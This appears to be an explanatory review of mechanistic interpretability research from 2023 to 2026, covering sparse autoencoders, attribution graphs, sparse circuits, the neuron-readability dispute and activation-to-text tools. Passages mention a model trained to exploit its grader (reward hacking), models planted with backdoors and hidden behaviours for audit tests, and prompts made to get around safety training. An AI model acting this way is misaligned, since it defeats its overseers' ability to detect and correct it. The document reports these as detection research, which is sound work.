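The network then gives every candidate answer *c* a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct. As *c* runs through its 113 possible values, the cosine completes *k* full cycles. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. With *k* = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The network adds up the scores for several values of *k*, called frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. Nanda and colleagues removed everything in the activations that didn't belong to these few frequencies, and the network still gave the right answers.

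They also used the explanation to study training, which was another case of a threshold making gradual change look sudden. The network's accuracy on sums it had not seen stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply, but measures based on the angles had already been rising steadily.

The result still stands for that network, but later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design could make it learn a different method for the same sums. So an explanation of one network doesn't automatically carry over to another that does the same job. The analysis was also easier because researchers could look for the task's known mathematical structure, and they don't know the corresponding structure for a task like writing an email.

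### From 4,096 features to 34 million

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to study language models without choosing a task first. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied them to a model with a single layer, and the autoencoder they examined most closely gave 4,096 features. It was unclear whether the technique would work on much larger models. Only eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

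Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic held this feature at a high value, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation, which showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour.

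The labels were less reliable than this demonstration suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that researchers named features after the texts that activated them most strongly. When the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, and the label fits only when the activation is high. The set of features was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder.

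### What the autoencoders left out

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder misses by replacing a model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. In 2024 OpenAI did this with GPT-4 and an autoencoder of 16 million features. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

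A reconstruction that raises a language model's average prediction error by 12% loses a lot, even though the increase can look small on the usual scale. Early measurements suggested that ten times more training computation lowers the error by about 11%, so the reconstruction would perform about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The missing part may also be the most important. Simple models already predict grammar and common phrases well, so an explanation can account for most of a large model's performance without covering anything that sets the large model apart.

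Participants in a written debate on the usefulness of interpretability disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation must cover. One estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance could leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, and that explaining what matters in GPT-4 would take about 99%. Another replied that the gap between the two models probably comes from a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, so an explanation could cover some of these without reaching 99% overall. Replacing a model's activations with a reconstruction can also disturb the model for uninteresting reasons, such as a change in the activations' overall size. But the second researcher accepted that listing all of a model's features and ruling out a deceptive one would require something like 99.9%.

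In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical setback, from trying to detect requests with harmful intent. A simple probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests that were missing from its training data. Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds. This was evidence against the team's hope that features would generalise better because they were closer to the model's own concepts. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The features could still be useful, since an autoencoder can find something nobody thought to look for, while a probe needs labelled examples of its target.

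### Tracing one answer at a time

Researchers developed transcoders to trace how one feature leads to another, which a list of active features doesn't show. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, again using only a few features at a time. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the layer and follow the connections between features. In 2024, *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* reported that transcoders worked about as well as autoencoders or better on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

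Anthropic then built transcoders that span all of a model's layers, as *Circuit Tracing* explains. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used one with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's smaller commercial model at the time. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. The graph includes uninterpretable error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

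Their simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features led to Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to lead to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had settled on the feature labels before running such tests, which made it harder to adjust their interpretation to fit the results.

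Some findings were more surprising. After the model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, features for those flaws were active in every conversation, even where they were irrelevant.

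These examples are the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, reports that the largest transcoder model in the companion work picked the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

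Other researchers have since extended the method and found new problems with it. Neuronpedia published replications by a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary neurons without a transcoder, as part of a renewed case for studying neurons directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a test on an artificial network whose workings were already known, the transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same output. The graph in the Dallas example also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence for the route through Texas, but it doesn't show how much of the direct link is real.

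### Networks designed to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the network instead of the tool used to study it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and little opportunity to combine unrelated functions.

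"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (2025) studied language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, it searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and its circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average, and it failed when the circuit was removed.

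Gao and colleagues provided a better test by predicting an unexpected mistake, which is much more convincing than only accounting for correct answers. They studied a circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list, and found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, so the model would close only one bracket even when the list was inside another. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

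Gao and colleagues fully worked through circuits for only three tasks, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. Large parts of their sparse models remain uninterpreted, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues concluded that such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. The researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the version presented at a 2026 conference, states the same limit. They had some early success in linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a feature in the first produced the expected change in the second.

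*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but raises doubts about the search used to find them. The same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. That circuit had about 30 parts, compared with 10 for choosing between "she" and "he", and was right more than 95% of the time. Since no model would have learned this rule from ordinary text, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

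The replication also searched for circuits using sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first person. Many of the circuits used the other rule and failed on these sentences. Part of the problem may be that this replication switched parts of the model off completely, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average. The fault also lies in how researchers extract circuits, and not necessarily in sparse training. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights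 in such models have a meaning of their own, far more than in an ordinary model.

### A score of zero

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led the sparse-circuit work, proposes two ways of measuring progress. In the first, which applies to features, researchers describe when a feature should be active, predict its activations from the description alone and put these predictions into the model. If the description is complete, the model should work as well as before.

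The second applies to circuits. It uses a test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. According to the explanation of the quotation-mark circuit, for example, only the type of the opening mark matters, so activations from any other program with the same type of mark should work equally well. If they don't, the circuit depends on something the explanation leaves out.

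Gao writes that the strictest versions of such measures give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Researchers therefore use weaker versions, and progress consists partly of moving to stricter ones. The 2022 circuit for names passed a test in which the other heads were fixed at their average output for similar sentences, which still carries information about the kind of sentence. The sparse circuits passed a slightly harder test that used averages over all the training text. Gao adds that researchers have a bad incentive to avoid stricter tests, because their results will look no more impressive than earlier ones.

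One reader replied that complete understanding is probably out of reach, because being certain of even one answer about a network requires showing that nothing elsewhere in it changes that answer, and so knowing all of its detail. This is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, since components can take over from one another, as in the 2022 circuit. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

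### Small networks that nobody can explain

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested how large a network it can fully explain, starting with the smallest. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

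ARC's standard for explanations is unusually demanding. It counts an explanation as good only if someone can use it to calculate how often the network is right, without running the network on examples. That calculation should be at least as accurate as using the same amount of computation to test the network on random lists and count the correct answers. The network with 432 parameters is right 95.3% of the time, and testing it on 10,000 random lists would typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of that figure.

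ARC's researchers managed this easily for a network with ten parameters and lists of two numbers. They showed that the network always multiplies each number by a positive constant and compares the results. The two constants differ slightly, so the network makes a mistake only when the numbers are almost the same. The researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the size of this difference. Measuring such a rare error by testing the network would take tens of thousands of lists.

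The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers, and checking every case separately is no longer practical. The researchers found that two neurons together keep track of the largest number so far, and that others hold the largest number excluding one particular entry. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time. These results would count as a success by the field's usual standards, but the researchers couldn't use what they knew about the trained network to estimate its accuracy well.

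No one appears to have explained these networks as of early December 2026. Volunteers who took up the challenge described more of the 432-parameter network, including how four of its neurons depend on the two largest numbers and on how long ago the largest one appeared, but they did not produce the required estimate. Hilton (2026) still described the models as uninterpreted in a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

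ARC has made progress on an easier problem, untrained networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights alone. For networks with four layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of running the network on random examples while using less than a hundredth of the computation. But it ignores the kind of structure that training creates, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks as a key open challenge. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC on random networks, calls methods for trained ones "remarkably hard". In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that the group will reach its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers.

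### Progress by measure

The record looks very different depending on which of these results one puts on the graph:

| Measure | Record | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the list | 4,096 in 2023, 34 million in 2024, 30 million in 2025 | One jump, then flat |
| Largest model with a traced circuit | InceptionV1 in 2020, GPT-2 small in 2022, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 | Large steps |
| Fidelity on simple tasks | Smaller circuits and slightly stricter tests since 2022 | Fairly smooth |
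| Fidelity on the strictest tests | Zero for every method in 2025; 32 parameters by ARC's standard | Barely moved |
| Usefulness compared with simpler tools | Autoencoders lost to probes in 2025 | Slow and uneven |

The number of features rose about 8,300-fold in eight months, or a doubling every two and a half weeks. This is the clearest jump in the record but also the least informative, because researchers set the number of features before training begins, so it mostly reflects their choices and budget. The more important finding in 2024 was that the features in a commercial model were interpretable at all, which the count doesn't measure.

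The models studied also grew quickly, but the explanations became narrower. Olah and colleagues explained what certain neurons in InceptionV1 do on almost any image, whereas an attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Researchers therefore moved to larger models partly by accepting less complete explanations. Explanations also came to require less effort. When the method worked, Lindsey and colleagues could usually get the overall picture from an attribution graph within one or two hours, though checking it took longer.

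Fidelity has improved more steadily on simple tasks. The 2022 circuit for names in GPT-2 small used 1,664 channels across 26 attention heads and did not attempt to explain the layers of neurons. Gao says that OpenAI's sparse circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison favours the newer work, because OpenAI trained its models to be easy to read and GPT-2 small was not trained that way. Fidelity for single components of ordinary models has risen less. The best example in the written debate was a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain earlier words. Its discoverers could account for 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, but only 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

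Scores on the strictest tests have barely risen, but a score of zero is hard to interpret because understanding could be improving steadily below the threshold. ARC's networks are more informative because they come in many sizes. If researchers could explain a network with 100 parameters next year and one with 400 the year after, the trend would be visible long before anyone could explain a language model. So far there are too few results to show a trend, and even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has almost four million times as many parameters as the largest network ARC believes it understands.

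Usefulness is the hardest measure to track because most early papers didn't compare their methods with simpler tools. When Google DeepMind made the comparison in 2025, the methods that came out of five years of increasingly detailed work on features did not beat one that predates most of that work. The practical gains since then have come mostly from tools that put activations into words but don't explain the computation that produced them.

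## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are readable

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed single neurons were too tangled to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, whose earlier work had helped establish that belief, argued in an essay that it was mostly wrong. If he is right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Two groups published technical studies in the next six weeks, and critics published objections. Nobody yet knows whether the essay was a key step, so the episode shows what a possible breakthrough looks like while it is happening.

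### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The case against the readability of single neurons began with two findings from the image-recognition network InceptionV1. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and Cammarata also found a circuit in 2019 in which a car detector in one layer seemed to spread its signal among several dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing "car" as a particular combination of dog neurons, which later neurons could decode.

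The 2022 experiments with tiny networks turned this idea into the theory of superposition. But those networks were short of neurons by design, so concluding that large networks also overlap unrelated features went beyond what the experiments showed.

Surveys of language models then seemed to support that conclusion. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. Shone and Dunlap list two more reasons researchers turned away from neurons: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact seemed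 to involve many neurons.

Cammarata says superposition would make a network like a knot. If a network can combine unrelated things in many almost equally good ways, knowing one thing a neuron responds to gives almost no clue to the others. Researchers would have to untangle the network before they could study anything in it.

### The argument of the October essay

Cammarata first reinterprets the two findings from InceptionV1. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Such an explanation is easy to find after the fact, because most pairs of objects have some shape in common. It becomes convincing if the neuron also responds to V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car.

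His objection to the car circuit is stronger. If the network were storing "car" among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover "car" from the combination, and Cammarata says none does. He never saw a second circuit of this kind, and he knows of no published example.

He then retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version's last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. More generous judging can't explain all of this improvement, because the deep layers were still hard to interpret when he retrained the original design.

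Cammarata also trained versions of the new design across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is the essay's best evidence against superposition, because the two explanations predict different results. If a network overlaps unrelated features when it runs short of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons like the cat-and-car one. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. The experiment covered only one family of networks doing one task, and deciding whether a neuron is readable takes some judgement, so it would help if another group repeated it.

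Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain why many neurons still respond to several things. In this process, a neuron adds related responses one after another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step makes sense. The danger is that a patient researcher can connect almost any two concepts by a chain of small steps. Watching the neuron during training partly guards against this, because the responses have to appear in the right order. Researchers could also give raters artificial neurons with randomly mixed responses and see how often they find a chain for those too.

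Neurons in modern language models can have negative as well as positive activations, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also have minor uses related to it. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

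Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that detected Colorado when positive and legal contracts when negative would count as two successes. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a 90% success rate for poles would mean that 81% of neurons had one main job at each pole, and many of those neurons would have two unrelated jobs.

### What the November studies measured

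Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, published a technical companion to the essay on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

They first asked how many neurons the model needs at any moment. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero. The model's average prediction error rose by 2.9%. By a common rule of thumb, that is like losing a little under half of the training computation. The same rule equates a 12% rise with losing nine-tenths, which was GPT-4's loss when it ran on an autoencoder's reconstruction in 2024. The comparison favours neurons, though, because removing weak activations leaves the strong ones unchanged, whereas an autoencoder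 has to rebuild everything. The result also doesn't show that anyone can read the remaining neurons.

To find out what those neurons do, Tigges and colleagues looked at which other neurons drove each strong activation and which ones used it. They sorted the activations into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

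AI research agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Activations guessed from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, in the range where the neuron fires strongly.
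- **Writing new text:** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and 4,995 where it doesn't, so about 2% of its flags would be right. A harder test would use passages that nearly fit the description, such as texts about Utah for a Colorado neuron.

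The simulation test is more demanding, since it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token. It resembles the test that Leo Gao proposed for features, but Gao's version would replace all features at once, which is much harder because errors add up. Writing new text is also a good check, because it tests the description on input that nobody used to form it. If the neuron fires, the description captures something that excites it, but other things may excite it too.

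Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap at Anthropic studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output when it fires, whereas most earlier studies examined what makes it fire. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases its output makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

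Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. This is evidence against arbitrary packing, but it is about a different question than Cammarata's 90% figure, because a neuron could do one clear thing each time it fires and still be hard to describe from its inputs. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

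In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons were generally better at picking out harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had also done worse than simple trained probes in 2025. Neurons have the advantage of needing no labels or extra training, and they steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

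Shone and Dunlap's most relevant test for hidden goals used models that researchers had deliberately trained to have unwanted behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. They compared each neuron before and after this training, and the changes helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This is an independent check because the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what the auditor should find. But the comparison requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the behaviour, and there might be no such copy if a goal developed gradually throughout training.

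### Superposition outside the neurons

Even if nearly every neuron is readable, superposition could still be real. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that models overlap features in the running total that the layers pass along, but not in the neurons. One reason given is that compression is much more necessary in the running total. This is plausible because the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 1.3 million neurons, which all add to a running total only a few thousand numbers long. If each neuron contributes something different, there are hundreds of contributions for each number in the total.

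Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. A Goodfire method that splits a model's parameters into separate components found fewer active components than there were neurons, although superposition among neurons should produce more.

On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while researchers still need tools to untangle the running total. The title of another post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, makes the same distinction. A reader's comment on that post says that a network may use concepts people don't recognise. For instance, someone who knew little thermodynamics might look at the part of a model that tracks entropy and see only an odd collection of texts. The V shape would be a simple example of such a concept, and would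 be evidence against superposition in that neuron but leave the general question open.

The original theory may also need revising. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition with rare, independent features. Real features often occur together, as "Colorado" and "Denver" do. If a network overlaps features that tend to occur together, the result could look a lot like Cammarata's related offshoots, and it would be hard to distinguish the two explanations using only a list of what each neuron responds to. Cammarata's experiment with networks of different sizes is valuable because it doesn't depend only on such lists.

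### Readable parts, unexplained behaviour

Other critics accept much of the evidence but doubt that it changes the outlook. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

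Part of the finding was also already known. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues, from Stanford and the non-profit research lab Transluce, reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, meaning that a circuit needs no more neurons than autoencoder features. They wrote that "not all neuron-based representations are uninterpretable", a much more modest claim than Cammarata's. Tigges and colleagues cite research on the meaning of neurons from 2021 onwards. The essay therefore looks more sudden to people who had followed only the autoencoder work. The new parts are the explanation for the classic counterexamples and the claim that neurons are normally readable.

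Readable neurons do not by themselves explain complex behaviour. Transluce's researchers could trace circuits through neurons before the essay appeared, but nobody has used such circuits to explain most of what a large model does. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The number of neurons involved is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, measuring the smallest share of neurons each could keep without its prediction error rising more than 2.9%, the same limit Goodfire used. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron description per second, reading the descriptions for a single token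 would take 79 hours.

inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure depends on what one counts. Goodfire's model has one shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had picked, or 7.8%. Including the shared expert raises the share they kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them. These corrections leave the main point standing, since the model can still do without most of its neurons on any one token. The growth with size is more serious for anyone who hopes to explain the largest models.

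### Why 1.7% and 90% do not belong on one curve

It is tempting to plot the 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 as a record of progress. If we assume that researchers took ten years to reach 1.7%, the usual formula would give a discontinuity of more than 500 years. But the two numbers measure different things:

| | 2023 survey | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What counts as one case | A neuron | One pole of a neuron |
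| What counts as success | A description predicts the neuron's activations well | The pole has one main job |

Whether a neuron counts as readable can depend on the definition of success. Suppose a neuron responds strongly only to text about the *Titanic* and weakly to all sorts of text about travel, and its strong activations account for 40% of the variation in its output. A description that perfectly predicts only the strong activations would explain 40% of the variation. The neuron would fail a test that requires at least half, but it would pass one that requires just one main function.

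Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. When he considers only strong activations, in small samples, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He included a single number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

The networks changed as well as the tests. Cammarata's own explanation for InceptionV1 is that newer designs produce more readable neurons. If that also holds for language models, some of the rise from 1.7% reflects a change in the networks rather than a better ability to read them. To find out how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the standard, someone would have to apply the 2023 test to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 standard to GPT-2 XL, then compare all four results.

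### What would settle it

The reaction to the essay so far is a poor guide to whether it is right. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it. But people can find an idea attractive even when it is wrong, as they did with the comma-free genetic code.

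The essay will have been a key step if the remaining work becomes largely routine. In that case, other groups should be able to produce descriptions of an unfamiliar model without Goodfire's help, and those descriptions should hold up. Raters who don't know which answer supports the theory should score near 90% when they label randomly chosen neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of this claim.

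The descriptions should also work on unusual texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests trying them on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get around safety training. These matter more than ordinary text because concealed behaviour may appear only in unusual conditions. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

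The hardest requirement is to combine many neuron descriptions into an explanation of behaviour that predicts something surprising. Gao and colleagues did this for a sparse model when they predicted that it would miscount brackets in a long list. If such predictions became common for ordinary large models, critics like Nanda would have good reason to change their minds.

Several results would suggest a false start. Someone might find a second circuit like the one with the car and the dogs, but with a later neuron that reads the combination. The size experiment might fail in language models, with small ones also mixing unrelated things. Or the descriptions might hold for strong activations while the behaviour that matters depends on many weak ones acting together. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weak activations does little harm on average, but an average over ordinary text could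 easily hide a large effect on a rare behaviour.

On the present evidence, it seems most likely that Cammarata is right about neurons but that the finding is not a key step. Three groups have found neurons more useful than the older view allowed, but none has shown that the rest of the work is routine. A full account would also have to cover the neurons that nobody understands. In a model with 1.3 million neurons, 2–4% of the poles would be roughly 50,000 to 100,000, and a hidden behaviour might depend on only a few of them.

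## Translating a network's internal activity into text

Describing a network neuron by neuron is slow, and someone still has to combine the descriptions into an account of what the network is doing. Several groups have instead tried translating a model's whole activation at one token into words, without first dividing it into neurons or features.

### Training a model to describe an activation

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced this version of the method.

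Nobody knows the right description of an activation, so researchers can't mark descriptions directly. But they can measure how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Training relies on this:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginnings of many texts and lists what a language model is probably "thinking about" where each one breaks off. Two copies of the model under study learn from these lists. One learns to write them from activations, and the other learns to recover activations from them.
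2. The verbalizer receives a new activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor reads the passages and outputs its estimate of the activation.
4. The training procedure adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in step 1.

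Steps 2 to 4 repeat over a large collection of activations. The score is

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Step 1 alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training on three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.75 means the squared error is a quarter of what guessing the mean would give, so the rebuilt activation is typically half as far from the original as the mean is.

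The imitation in step 1 and the penalty in step 4 keep the descriptions readable. A description can score well without being readable English, and in early experiments without step 1, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores kept rising.

### Oracles, concept decoders and a lens

Three related tools differ mainly in what they take in and give out:

| Tool | Takes in | Gives out |
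|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A free description |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer |
| Predictive concept decoder | Activations and a question | A short list of concepts and an answer based on it |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | A ranked list of words |

An activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. An oracle is convenient if an investigator knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer, a cue that a natural language autoencoder doesn't get. For example, an oracle asked whether a model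 inferred that the user was a Russian speaker may answer yes because the question makes that plausible.

A predictive concept decoder translates a network's internal activity into text in two stages. In the version that Huang, Choi and colleagues built at Transluce (*Predictive Concept Decoders*, 2025), an encoder picks 16 concepts for each token from a list of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions from those concepts alone. A user can then compare the answer with the concepts the encoder picked. For example, the model they studied often gets decimals wrong, treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts were involved, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and the encoder had picked date concepts in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, so here the tool had identified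 a real cause.

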